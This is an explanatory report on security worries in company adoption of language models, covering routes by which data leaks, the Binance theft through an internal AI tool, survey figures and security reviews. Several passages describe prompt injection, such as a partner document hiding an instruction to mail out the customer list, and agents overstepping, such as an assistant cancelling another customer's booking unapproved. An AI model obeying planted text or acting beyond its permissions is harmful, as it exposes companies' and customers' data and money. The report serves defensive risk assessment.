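# Security worries and company adoption of language models

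## How companies use language models and how their data can leak

Language models are AI systems that read and write text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies use them to draft documents, answer customers, write software and search internal files. Much of this work involves confidential text, such as contracts, customer records, source code or salary lists. Data leakage occurs when confidential information reaches people or systems not entitled to it. Companies cite fear of leakage as one reason for holding back language model projects.

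A company's risk of leaking data depends largely on how it uses language models. If an employee pastes a contract into a free chatbot, the text goes to the chatbot's provider, whereas a bank that runs a model in its own data centre can keep the text in-house.

### Where the text goes and who can read it

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sells several of the common arrangements and publishes data rules for each, so its terms are a convenient example. Other providers' terms differ in detail.

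A company has the least control over its data when an employee uses a public chatbot on a personal account. The text goes to the provider's servers under an agreement with the employee, not the employer. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This default also applies to paying individuals, since OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* lists the Free, Plus and Pro plans together. Opting out covers only new conversations. The provider's rules may allow its staff to read the text, and anyone who gets into the employee's account can read it too. The employer usually cannot read or delete it, and an employee who leaves the company keeps the whole history.

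With a business subscription, the text still goes to the provider's servers, but the company holds the contract. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and it offers them encryption, single sign-on, staff roles and, for eligible customers, a choice of storage region. Chats stay in the user's account until the user deletes them, though owners of an Enterprise plan can set a retention period of 90 days or more. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, summarises OpenAI's terms as allowing only authorised personnel on the provider's side to view customers' conversations, and only for listed purposes. Employees may think less about who can read their chats within their own company. Since a change in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, a workspace's administrators can view,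 export and delete any conversation in it. OpenAI also lets large customers feed workspace logs into their own monitoring tools.

Many companies build applications on a provider's programming interface, or API. For example, an insurer's claims software might send a letter to the model and file the summary it returns. The text is then stored in at least two places, the insurer's records and the provider's. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps logs for up to 30 days to catch abuse, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to prevent harm. These logs may include prompts and answers. Approved customers can get zero data retention, under which OpenAI promises, with some exceptions, not to store prompts and answers after processing them. If the application also uses outside tools, the firms that run those tools keep the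 data they receive under their own rules.

A company can also run a model on its own machines. It downloads a model whose developer has released the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and installs it like other software. The text the model processes can then stay on the company's network, where no outside provider can read it. The company's system administrators can still read it, and so can an intruder who reaches the machines or their logs. The company also has to handle patching and access control itself. Some firms rent the machines from a cloud company instead, which then does part of that work.

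An agent is a language model that can act, for example by writing to a database or sending a message. A company's exposure depends mainly on what the agent is permitted to do, rather than on whether the model runs on a provider's servers or the company's own. The agent can send text anywhere its permissions allow, and everyone it can write to can read that text. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a South Korean newspaper column, the lawyer 이광욱 (Lee Kwang-wook, 2026) contrasts a model that only answers questions with one that searches company files, sends e-mail and operates payment systems. Lee argues that the more systems a company connects, the more easily a bad judgment in one causes a leak or a loss in another. Retention terms do not offset this risk. OpenAI's dedicated agents service keeps data until the customer deletes it and does not offer zero data retention.

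### Four routes to a leak

The simplest leak happens without an attacker, when an employee puts confidential text into a prompt and the provider stores it or trains on it. Desai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGPT*, list customers' personal details, proprietary designs and access keys among the things staff paste. In their example, a software engineer trying to fix a login error copies the whole error message into the model, along with a working key to a live system. Because the engineer is doing ordinary work, they treat accidental leakage as a separate threat from deliberate attack. A break-in at the provider or a court order can expose stored text, while a model trained on the text might later reproduce pieces of it for a stranger.

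Data can also leak within a company. An internal assistant typically searches the company's files for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. If the search has wider access rights than the person asking, a junior employee can get an answer drawn from the board's papers. Data can also leak when the search follows each employee's access rights but those rights are too broad. A salary spreadsheet may sit unnoticed for years in a folder open to all staff, and a good search tool will find it in seconds.

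Even an assistant that never quotes a record can give it away. As Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, point out, someone who asks a series of well-chosen questions can piece together hidden facts from harmless-looking answers. They derive a ceiling on this kind of leak. Take two versions of a database that differ in a single record, and suppose the difference moves the model's score for any possible next token (a word or part of a word) by at most Δ. The probability of any particular answer then differs between the two versions by a factor of at most e^ε, where

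ε ≤ 2ΔL / T.

L is the length of the answer in tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random as it rises. A small ε means that the answer reveals little about whether the record is there. Long answers can therefore reveal more than short ones, and a higher temperature reveals less but usually makes the answers worse. This limit is theoretical and not based on any company's system. It also helps little with the salary spreadsheet, because a record that the assistant repeats word for word has a large Δ, which makes the limit too high to protect anybody.

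Prompt injection does involve an attacker, who plants text in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. In Lee's example, a company asks its assistant to summarise a document from a business partner, and the document contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The attack is possible because a model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Lee thinks it is not enough to tell the model to ignore outside instructions, and recommends restricting what it can open and where it can send information, to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Many companies also install guardrails, controls outside the model that check, alter or block its inputs, outputs or actions.

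The remaining route is an agent's own actions, which can leak data even without planted text. An agent may attach the wrong file to an e-mail or copy customer details into a log that many employees can read. An intruder with a stolen login can also put the agent to work. Lee observes that attackers can misuse accounts and permissions that the company granted properly, and that checking who has logged in does not establish whether the company allows what they are doing. The routes can also combine, since injected text does far more damage in an agent that can send e-mail than in a model that can only show an answer to one employee.

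### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Five days later, Binance published its own account of the theft, which Muncaster (2026) follows step by step in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but by then the attackers knew who worked on the wallets. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and sent a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer to get into an internal AI tool, then used the tool to take over the computers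 of the first engineer and a third. One of those computers held a token for deploying software, which the attackers used nine days later to run a script against the service that signs transactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the first currency they took left five wallets within four minutes, and that about $2.85 billion of the total had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November.

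Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the hack was new because of the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The poisoned download, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission were all classic methods, and "none of it required a model". Segal called it the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. He has an interest in the subject, since his firm sells a system that spots suspicious activity in video calls, but his reading fits Binance's account better than Landymore's (2026) headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Landymore reports that the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June, but a malicious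 advertisement for any other software would have worked just as well.

The thieves took money, not documents, but on 20 October they used the access of a legitimate company tool, which is also how data can leak through an agent. Muncaster does not describe how the tool let them into the other two computers, and they might have found another way in without it. EconoTimes, the only outlet found to carry the remark, reported in *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, later said the company had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. Binance kept using AI, but rebuilt the tool and its access controls, tightened staff permissions and spent more on AI-based monitoring.

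### What counts as a security worry

Managers often use "security" loosely and confuse it with three related worries, one of which is legal uncertainty. Even when no data has leaked, a company may not know whether it can lawfully send customer data to a provider abroad, or who pays if something goes wrong. A leak is both a security problem and a legal one. Under South Korean law, Lee notes, a company must protect the personal data it handles and supervise any outside AI firm that processes the data for it, however well known that firm is.

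Wrong answers are a separate worry from leaks. A chatbot that invents a refund policy costs its owner money without disclosing any data. A model can also do harm without an attacker, for example by insulting a customer, favouring one group of job applicants over another, or deleting a database during a routine task. Desai and colleagues likewise treat biased and abusive output separately from leakage, and use different filters against each. An agent that mistakenly mails a confidential file to the wrong person both leaks data and does harm without an attacker. The distinction matters because a tool that stops staff from pasting passwords will not make a model's answers more accurate, and a survey with a single box for "risk and security" cannot show which of these worries a manager had in mind.

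### Who decides, and what a brake looks like

A business unit, such as sales or customer service, usually wants the project and often pays for it. It may begin with a pilot, a trial with few users or restricted data. Deployment means putting the model into regular use, and production means using it for real work, with real data or customers. Before a project may touch company data or go live, it commonly has to pass a security review, an internal check under the company's security chief. Lawyers look at privacy law and liability, and the purchasing department negotiates with the supplier and asks for its certificates. Lee wants security and legal staff to review a project together from the start, because a supplier's written promise to take responsibility does not free the company from its own legal duties. In many firms any of these people can stop a project, and their incentives differ.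 The business unit gains if the project succeeds, while the security chief takes the blame for a breach and gets little credit for a launch.

When worry does slow a company down, the brake can take four forms:

- No adoption: the company decides against language models, or bans them, as Samsung did for a time after staff pasted source code into ChatGPT.
- Delay: the project goes ahead, but months later than the business unit planned.
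- A reduced project: the company goes live with less, for instance with public documents only, fewer users, or an agent that may read records but not change them.
- Use that moves out of sight: staff turn to AI tools that the employer has not authorised. The common name for such unapproved use is shadow AI.

Adoption statistics capture the first of these best. A delayed project may look like no project in one year's survey and like a success in the next, and a company that has cut an agent down to a search box still counts as a user of AI. Unapproved use is the hardest to measure, because a company may report that it does not use language models while its staff put company text into personal accounts, the arrangement it controls least. Staff also have reason to keep quiet, since reporting a problem could mean admitting that they pasted a client's file into a forbidden chatbot. Segal made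 a similar point to The Jerusalem Post about fake job interviews, where an employee who suspects that something went wrong must admit to job hunting in order to report it.

Companies buy contracts, private hosting and guardrails partly to remove these obstacles to adoption. A control's decision effect is the difference it makes to whether, when or how widely a company deploys a language model. A control provides real safety when it measurably reduces the chance or size of harm, including harm to people other than the buyer. It provides reassurance when it raises confidence without a matching fall in risk. A filter that satisfies the security chief but misses most of the secrets employees paste into prompts would have a large decision effect, nearly all of it due to reassurance.

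## How often firms name security as the reason for holding back

Published estimates of how many companies hold back on AI because of worries about security or data run from about 6% to 98%. The 6% is the share of European Union firms with at least ten employees that have considered AI, do not use it, and give data protection as a reason. The 98% comes from PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures. In 2024 it surveyed 100 executives at very large American companies, and 98% said their companies had paused generative AI projects until they had policies in place.

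The same company could fit both results. For example, a manufacturer might have paused work on a chatbot for two months in 2023 while its lawyers wrote a policy, then launched it. Its executive would have answered yes in PagerDuty's survey. The EU's statisticians would count the manufacturer as a user of AI and would not ask about the concerns behind the pause.

### The European Union's figures

Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys 157,000 firms about their use of information technology, according to Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among the reasons for not using AI in Eurostat's March 2026 report, *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union*, a lack of skills comes first at 70.3%, followed by uncertainty about the legal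 consequences and concern about data protection.

These percentages need a denominator, and many articles leave it out. The AI Council at BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it* supplies one from Eurostat's database. (The council advises the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry.) The percentages refer only to firms that had considered using AI and were not using it. In 2025 that group made up 11.1% of the firms in the survey's scope. Within it, 52.72% gave concerns about violating data protection and privacy as a reason, so the share of all firms is

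0.5272 × 0.111 ≈ 0.059, or about 5.9%.

Eurostat publishes its own conversion for missing expertise, 7.76% of all firms. The same multiplication gives 7.80%, so rounding makes little difference.

| Reason for not using AI, EU, 2025 | Share of firms that considered AI but do not use it | Share of all firms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant expertise | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 6.0% |
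| Data protection and privacy | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| AI not useful for the firm | 17.8% | 2.0% |

Out of every 100 firms, about 20 use AI, 11 have considered it without using it, and 69 have done neither. Eurostat has no data on why those 69 don't use it. Markeviciute overlooks this group in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, concluding that most companies see AI's value because only about 2% of medium-sized and large firms answered that it was not useful to them. A builder who has never thought about AI may well regard it as useless, but would not be counted in the 2%. The data-protection figure may also miss firms that ruled AI out so early, on a vague sense that it was unsafe, that they would say they never considered it.

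Markeviciute's numbers are still useful for comparing firms by size. Data protection was named by 7.95% of medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees) and 9.31% of larger ones. These appear to be shares of all firms in each size band, but 55% of the larger firms already use AI and so could not give a reason for not using it. Dividing 9.31% by the remaining 45% suggests that about a fifth of large non-users name data protection, compared with about 7% of non-users of all sizes.

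Firms could give several reasons, and the four in the table add up to 194%, which limits how much any single reason can explain. If 70.3% of the firms named a lack of expertise, at most 29.7%, or 3.3% of all firms, can have named data protection without also naming expertise. At least 44% of the firms worried about data protection would therefore still have lacked the expertise for the project even if a provider had offered a perfect guarantee of confidentiality.

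Among firms that had considered AI but did not use it, the share naming data protection as a reason rose from 48.83% in 2024 to 52.72% in 2025, while the share calling AI useless fell from 20.68% to 17.79%. The AI Council at BCCI warns that two observations do not establish a trend. The group also changes from year to year, because firms that start using AI leave it. If 49 of 100 such firms are worried about data protection and eight of the others adopt AI, the worried firms make up 53% of those left, even though their number has not changed.

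The 2025 figures appear to be the latest for the whole EU, but Germany has already published its 2026 results. The share of German firms using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a single year, according to *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an announcement by Destatis, the national statistical office. Germany differs from the EU as a whole, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the 11-point rise is nearly twice the 5.9% of EU firms that had considered AI, did not use it and named data protection as a reason, so some of the firms counted in 2025 may have since adopted AI.

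Eurostat's wording also differs from what a security chief would mean by security. Concern about "violation of data protection and privacy" covers fear of breaking the law as well as fear of data theft. The survey has no separate answer for prompt injection, stolen credentials or a misbehaving agent. Its definition of AI includes image recognition and autonomous robots as well as language generation, so a factory that hesitates to film its workers with a quality-control camera gives the same answer as a law firm that hesitates to put client files into a chatbot.

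This survey leaves out the financial sector. Banks and insurers hold a lot of confidential data and answer to strict supervisors, so 5.9% may be too low for the economy as a whole.

### The European Central Bank's survey

The European Central Bank and the European Commission regularly survey firms about their access to finance, mostly by telephone with senior executives. The December 2025 round, which had a target sample of about 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries, included questions about AI. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports that about 70% of firms use AI, with 33% using it very rarely or only in experiments, 31% moderately and 7% significantly. The 70% figure is far above Eurostat's 20%, partly because it includes the firms that use AI very rarely or only in experiments, and because it gives more weight to firms with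 more employees, which use AI more.

Interviewers then asked all 4,614 firms without significant AI use to name the two biggest reasons why they did not use AI, or did not use it more. Of these firms, 2,914 (63%) already used AI, so most of the answers come from companies explaining why they did not use it more. Eurostat's question about barriers excludes companies that already use AI.

Firms most often cited a lack of skills (25%), followed by concerns about data, privacy or ethics (19%) and incompatibility with existing systems (19%). Fewer said that AI was not useful to them (16%), that they distrusted its results (13%) or that the costs exceeded the benefits (9%).

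Ferrando and colleagues describe these numbers as shares of firms, but the six add up to 101%. If most firms had given two reasons, as asked, shares of firms would add up to nearly 200%. The numbers look more like shares of all answers. In that case, since each firm could pick a reason only once, up to 38% of firms may have named data, privacy or ethics, twice the better-known figure of 19%. The ranking of the reasons would be the same either way.

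The ECB's category also combines worries that have different remedies. A company afraid of leaking its customer list and one afraid that a hiring tool will favour men would choose the same answer. Eurostat asks about ethics separately, and 3.45% of medium-sized firms named it, compared with 7.95% for data protection. Data worries may therefore account for most of the answers in the ECB's category, although the two surveys asked different firms different questions.

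Eurostat's survey lets a firm tick data protection alongside every other reason, however minor the worry. The ECB's survey limits firms to their main reasons, so a firm may leave out data protection because other reasons matter more. This affects the comparison between large and small firms. Large firms gave data, privacy or ethics as a reason 23% of the time and firms with fewer than 250 employees 16%, but the smaller firms were also much more likely to say that AI was no use to them (20% against 8%). If the figures are shares of answers, leaving out "not useful" raises 23% to 25% and 16% to 20%, which narrows the gap from seven points to five. Small firms therefore seem less worried partly because more of them see no use for AI.

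Financial firms are absent from this survey too.

### American figures and a different European answer

The US Census Bureau runs a frequent survey of business conditions, the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. On 17 November 2025 it added questions about AI, including why a business does not use it, as Grundy and Breaux report in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The bureau labels the results experimental, and only about 10% of the firms it contacts respond. Statisticians can correct for the size and industry of the firms that reply, but it is much harder to correct for their interest in AI, and firms with strong views on it may be more likely to fill in a long form about it.

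In the bureau's first AI supplement, in 2023 and 2024, the most common reason firms gave for not using AI was that it did not apply to their business. This fits with Eurostat's survey, which asks for reasons only from firms that have considered AI and so leaves out 69 firms in 100. That restriction removes most of the uninterested firms from the sample, which makes every other reason look more common.

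US adoption figures also depend on how a user is defined. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for their tasks, sometimes without the firm having formally adopted it.

In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer poll in which 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat larger firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management", software that helps managers assign work or judge performance. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives high costs and a shortage of skills as the obstacles to wider use. Cost came last in the ECB's survey, but there firms had to say that costs exceeded the expected benefits,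 which is a stronger statement than that AI is expensive. Firms asked about managing staff by software will also think of different problems than firms asked about AI in general. Skills rank at or near the top in all of these European surveys, while the rank of data worries varies with the question.

### Surveys by companies with something to sell

PagerDuty's 98% figure is now mainly of historical interest, because in early 2024 many large companies were still writing their first rules for generative AI and it was normal to pause until they were finished. The executives surveyed worked at Fortune 1000 companies, the thousand largest in the United States by revenue. Some later accounts say 1,000 executives were surveyed, apparently confusing the name of the list with the sample size.

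PagerDuty's result is hard to apply to other companies and other questions. Very large firms have legal departments and formal approval procedures, so they have someone whose job is to call a pause, while a twenty-person joinery does not. An executive who confirms a pause also hasn't said how long it lasted, how many projects it affected or whether the company feared a data leak, since policies also deal with copyright, accuracy and the use of AI in hiring. The small sample of 100 is a lesser problem. If PagerDuty had drawn the executives at random, the true share would probably lie between 93% and 99%.

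AvePoint, which sells software for managing and protecting company data, surveyed 775 leaders for a 2025 report and presented data security as one of the main reasons for slow roll-outs of AI assistants. Its sample is nearly eight times the size of PagerDuty's, which reduces random error but not selection bias. Leaders who can describe a slow roll-out work at companies that have decided to roll something out, so the finding again leaves out firms that never considered AI.

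Both vendors gain when managers regard AI as risky without their products. Their numbers can still be accurate, but this incentive affects which questions they ask and which answers they headline, and a vendor has little reason to commission a survey on whether customers lack interest. The statistical offices sample far more carefully, but their AI questions have to suit both a robot factory and a translation agency, so they learn little about any one kind of worry. Eurostat's 5.9% is the figure to start from when estimating how many firms have stayed out of AI over data protection. A high figure like PagerDuty's is at least plausible as the share of big companies that have at some point stopped a language model project to think about risk.

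### Whether worry grows with use

If firms discover the risks of AI only after they start working with it, a survey that finds many worried firms may have found many that already use AI. The ECB's results give this some support. Firms in information technology and research use AI the most. Only 9% of them do not use it at all, and 28% use it significantly. They also gave data, privacy or ethics as a reason for holding back more often than any other sector, at 26%. Large firms use AI more than small ones (87% against about 65%) and also worry more.

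Other groups do not fit this pattern. Firms backed by venture capital are among the most advanced users, yet only 9% of their answers concerned data, privacy or ethics. The share was 12% for firms less than five years old, although Ferrando and colleagues find that the youngest firms use AI intensively more often than middle-aged ones. The share also does not rise steadily with AI use across countries. It was 16% in Italy and Ireland, where the fewest firms use AI, 21% in a middle group that includes Spain and France, and 18% in the group with the most users, which includes Germany and the Netherlands.

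These differences seem to depend more on what a company stands to lose than on how much AI it uses. A large, old company has decades of customer records, a compliance department and a well-known name. A start-up may have few records and more urgent problems, and 39% of the answers from venture-backed firms concerned a lack of skills. Ferrando and colleagues similarly suggest that large firms worry more because of regulation, the data they govern and the scrutiny they face. A direct test would compare AI users with non-users of the same size in the same industry, but the paper reports the two groups' reasons together.

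Cette and colleagues used Eurostat's surveys for 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 to compare 24 industries in 15 EU countries, with 1,400 observations in total. They found that every obstacle to AI became more common as AI spread. Lack of expertise increased the most, and legal uncertainty and data protection concerns also rose substantially, while cost stayed roughly flat.

A rise of this kind partly reflects how obstacles are measured. Cette and colleagues express them as shares of all surveyed firms, but only firms that have considered AI can name one. When more firms consider AI, the share naming each obstacle rises, even if those firms are no more worried than earlier ones were. The same effect appears between countries. In 2025, 47.68% of the Bulgarian firms that had considered AI without using it named data protection, not far below the EU's 52.72%. But only 4.89% of Bulgarian firms had considered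 AI without using it, so those naming data protection made up just 2.3% of all firms. That low share mainly reflects how few firms were in this group, not much greater confidence in AI.

Cette and colleagues ran a more telling test by checking whether worried industries use AI less. They combined concerns about data protection, ethics and legal uncertainty into one index and compared it with extensive use, meaning the share of firms using at least three AI technologies. They controlled for country, industry, skills and regulation. On average over the years up to 2024, an index one standard deviation (a measure of how widely observations spread) higher was associated with extensive use 0.16 standard deviations lower. In 2025 the estimate was +0.07, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second index, which combined missing expertise, unsuitable data, incompatible systems and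 a lack of usefulness, had a strong negative link with extensive use that year.

They read this as the natural course of adoption. Early on, worries about law, ethics and privacy held firms back from an unfamiliar technology, and by 2025 the limit was whether a firm had the people, data and systems to use it. This reading is plausible. If it is right, the worry did once slow adoption, but it kept rising in surveys after it had stopped distinguishing the industries that used AI widely from the rest.

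The change is less certain than it looks because the margins of error around the two estimates overlap (roughly −0.27 to −0.05 for the earlier years and −0.10 to +0.25 for 2025). Industries that report one obstacle also tend to report the others, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the obstacles when they entered them individually. Worries may keep an industry's AI use low, but an industry may also report more worries because so many of its firms are still undecided. The researchers tried to address this by replacing each country's answers with the average from the other countries, and their main result for all obstacles together held up.

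When the researchers tested the obstacles one at a time, poor data protection was linked to less extensive use of AI, but not clearly to whether firms used AI at all. The other obstacles were linked to both. If that finding is right, worry about data mostly keeps companies that already use AI from extending it to more of their work.

A similar pattern appeared a decade earlier with cloud computing, the renting of storage and software on a provider's machines. In Eurostat's 2014 survey, 19% of EU firms paid for cloud services. These firms most often named the risk of a security breach as a limit on further use (39%). Firms that did not use the cloud most often gave a lack of knowledge about it as the reason (42%). By 2023, the share of firms paying for cloud services had risen to 45%.

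Cloud use more than doubled despite the worry about security. The worry may still have slowed the growth, but nobody can observe how fast firms would have adopted the cloud without it. Providers also had nine years to respond to it with better contracts, certificates and controls. Some of the growth may have come from those improvements, in which case the 2014 complaints were useful information about what customers wanted fixed.

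### Reasons given and decisions made

All of these surveys record which reasons managers choose from a list. Citing data protection makes a company look careful, while admitting that nobody there has the expertise does not. An executive who doubts that a project will be profitable may also find it easier to mention privacy. The surveys can also understate security concerns, because respondents may not know why a project stopped. A sales director whose project was rejected in a security review may never learn the reason, and the finance director who answers the ECB's telephone call may never have heard of the project.

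Even an honest answer doesn't show what a firm would have done without the security worry. A firm that names data protection might have gone live a year earlier, or it might have stopped a month later because it lacked expertise. Surveys of delayed projects, such as one by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates, are more concrete because they cover a particular project with a planned date, but they too rely on someone's judgement of what caused the delay.

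The ECB's December 2025 survey included an experiment on a different subject that shows how researchers could do better. Interviewers asked firms to guess what share of their competitors had invested in AI. About 80% guessed too low, by an average of 18 percentage points. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the firms the true figure, then asked every firm about its plans. Firms that heard the figure raised the share of their own investment they planned to spend on AI by nearly two percentage points. The average planned share was 9%. Because the firms were chosen at random, the difference in plans measures the effect of the information.

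Researchers could use the same design for security by offering a random half of firms a binding promise of zero data retention, or an insurer's guarantee against the cost of a leak. They could then compare both halves' plans and, a year later, their use of AI. None of the surveys described here did this, so they don't show how many of the firms that named data protection as a reason for holding back would otherwise have deployed AI.

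## How a security review delays or shrinks a project

Security worries mostly slow a project at the security review. Reviews differ between companies, but many follow similar steps. Suppose an insurer wants a language model that reads claim letters, looks up the customer's policy and drafts a reply for a claims handler to send. The pilot used made-up letters and went well, so the claims department asks to use real ones.

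The insurer might later turn this assistant into an agent that updates claim records, e-mails customers and pays small claims itself. On 1 May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance on agents, written with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out an agent that reads medical reports and pays claims.

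### Request and data classification

The claims department first fills in a form describing what the assistant does, who will use it, which data it reads and where the text goes. Vague answers cause the first delay. An answer like "customer data" could mean a name or a surgeon's report, so the reviewer sends the form back and it rejoins the queue. A request for an agent must also list everything the agent may do. The agencies suggest considering other solutions first, including dropping the task. If half of the insurer's letters come from customers who misread the same form, rewriting that form would be safer.

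The reviewer then classifies the data by how much harm disclosing it would do. Claim letters are hard to classify because one attachment may contain an address, a bank account number and a diagnosis. Either somebody sorts the letters or the whole collection gets the strictest label. The owner of each database must also approve access, and an owner in another department has little reason to hurry. With an agent, the reviewer has to classify changes to data as well as access to it, because someone who changes a customer's account number can divert a payment.

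### Questions to the supplier

The reviewer next sends the supplier a questionnaire about where the supplier stores text and for how long, who can read it, which subcontractors receive it and how quickly the supplier reports a breach. A large supplier may reply with a standard pack of documents that doesn't match the questions. A small supplier may have to pass the questions on to the company whose model it resells.

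An agent usually involves more suppliers, because each outside tool it uses has a supplier. Many companies connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced in late 2024. It lets a tool such as a claims database search work with any compatible model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that companies keep a list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. They warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones, and that a tool can send instructions back to the model.

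*Understanding How Enterprises Adopt the Model Context Protocol for LLM-Driven Software Engineering* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 practitioners at eight internet and finance companies. The interviews were mainly about software engineering but also covered security. The finance teams avoided connections to outside services altogether and used the protocol for internal tools such as task management. This leaves a reviewer fewer suppliers to question, but it also makes the project smaller.

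Chen and colleagues conclude that the finance teams face almost no risk of leaks or outside attacks. This goes too far, because data can still leak between coworkers, and a claim letter can carry a hidden instruction into a system with no outside connections. Their participants also liked that adding a tool usually only requires registering it. But this makes a security review go out of date, since an agent approved with three tools in spring may have ten by autumn.

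### Listing the threats

The reviewer and the engineers then write down how someone could misuse the system and what would limit the damage, which security staff call threat modelling. The list for the assistant is fairly short: a customer could hide instructions in a letter, a handler could look up a neighbour's claim, and a log could keep copies of medical reports. This step tends to stall when they try to estimate how likely each problem is, because nobody has figures for how often such things happen.

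Tools that are harmless individually can be dangerous when an agent combines them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, whose permissions the company checked only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. A reviewer who wants to rule this out has to consider combinations of tools, and the number of pairs alone rises from three with three tools to 45 with ten.

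The agencies recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task needs and checking them at every request. Few of the teams that Chen and colleagues studied came close. Only 30% could set permissions for individual functions, and most of the others distinguished only between administrators and ordinary users. Only 20% of participants reported active defences such as detecting prompt injection, although 80% of those at internet companies named prompt injection and overstepped permissions as the main risks.

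With 20 interviewees, 20% is four people, so these percentages are weak evidence about companies in general. The sample also includes only people who already use the protocol, leaving out companies whose reviewers rejected it. Still, if a reviewer insisted on narrow permissions, most of these teams would have to build them, which takes time.

### Contract, conditions and sign-off

While the engineers work on the threats, lawyers and the purchasing department negotiate the contract. Liability is a common sticking point because the insurer wants the supplier to cover the full cost of a leak, and the supplier wants to pay no more than its fees. An agent makes it harder to show who was responsible for a loss. The agencies note that when several agents and tools contribute to a wrong payment, it can be difficult to tell which of them caused it. All 20 of Chen and colleagues' participants said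 the hardest part of repairing faults was finding where they had occurred. An insurer that cannot find the fault will struggle to make the supplier pay, even under a generous contract.

Reviewers can also shrink a project by approving it with conditions. The insurer's reviewer might allow letters but exclude medical reports, limit the project to 50 users and forbid automatic sending. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents little access and autonomy at first, then extending both as tests support it. They also want a person to approve any action that has a large impact or is hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions those are. The insurer's agent could then prepare a payment but not send it without a person's approval.

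GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes the kind of action a security review is meant to catch. An AI assistant in Australia reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking system allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

Conditions also cause delay, because someone has to build the approval screen or strip out the medical reports. Conditions can also outlast their purpose. If the reviewer limits the assistant to 50 users "for now" and nobody has the job of lifting the limit, it becomes permanent.

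Finally, a named manager signs to accept the remaining risk. That manager is then answerable for a leak, and so has a reason to wait for one more test or refer the decision to a committee. Approval for an agent also doesn't last as long, because the agencies call for continuous monitoring and regular reassessment. A new tool or model may send the project back to an earlier step.

### How long projects wait

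*The State of AI Friction* (Steffen, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Of these, 126 (82.9%) agreed that data security or compliance reviews had delayed their AI projects on the way to production. EMA asked those 126 how long the delays had lasted.

| Length of delay | Share of the 126 reporting delays | Share of all 152 (calculated) |
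|---|---|---|
| Days | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Weeks | 28.6% | 23.7% |
| 1–3 months | 37.3% | 30.9% |
| 4–6 months | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| 7–12 months | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| More than 12 months | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Two-thirds of respondents who had delays waited a month or more, and 29.4% waited four months or more. Among all respondents, the shares were 55% and 24%.

The sponsor, Protegrity, sells software that protects data, for example by replacing sensitive values with stand-ins. Protegrity (2026) calls the report independent in its press release, but the report's cover says that EMA prepared it for a client. On its website, Protegrity blames the delays solely on companies' failure to protect their data in a way that lets AI use it freely. One survey question asked how valuable "AI-ready data without roadblocks" would be, which few people would rate poorly, and 91.5% answered very or extremely valuable.

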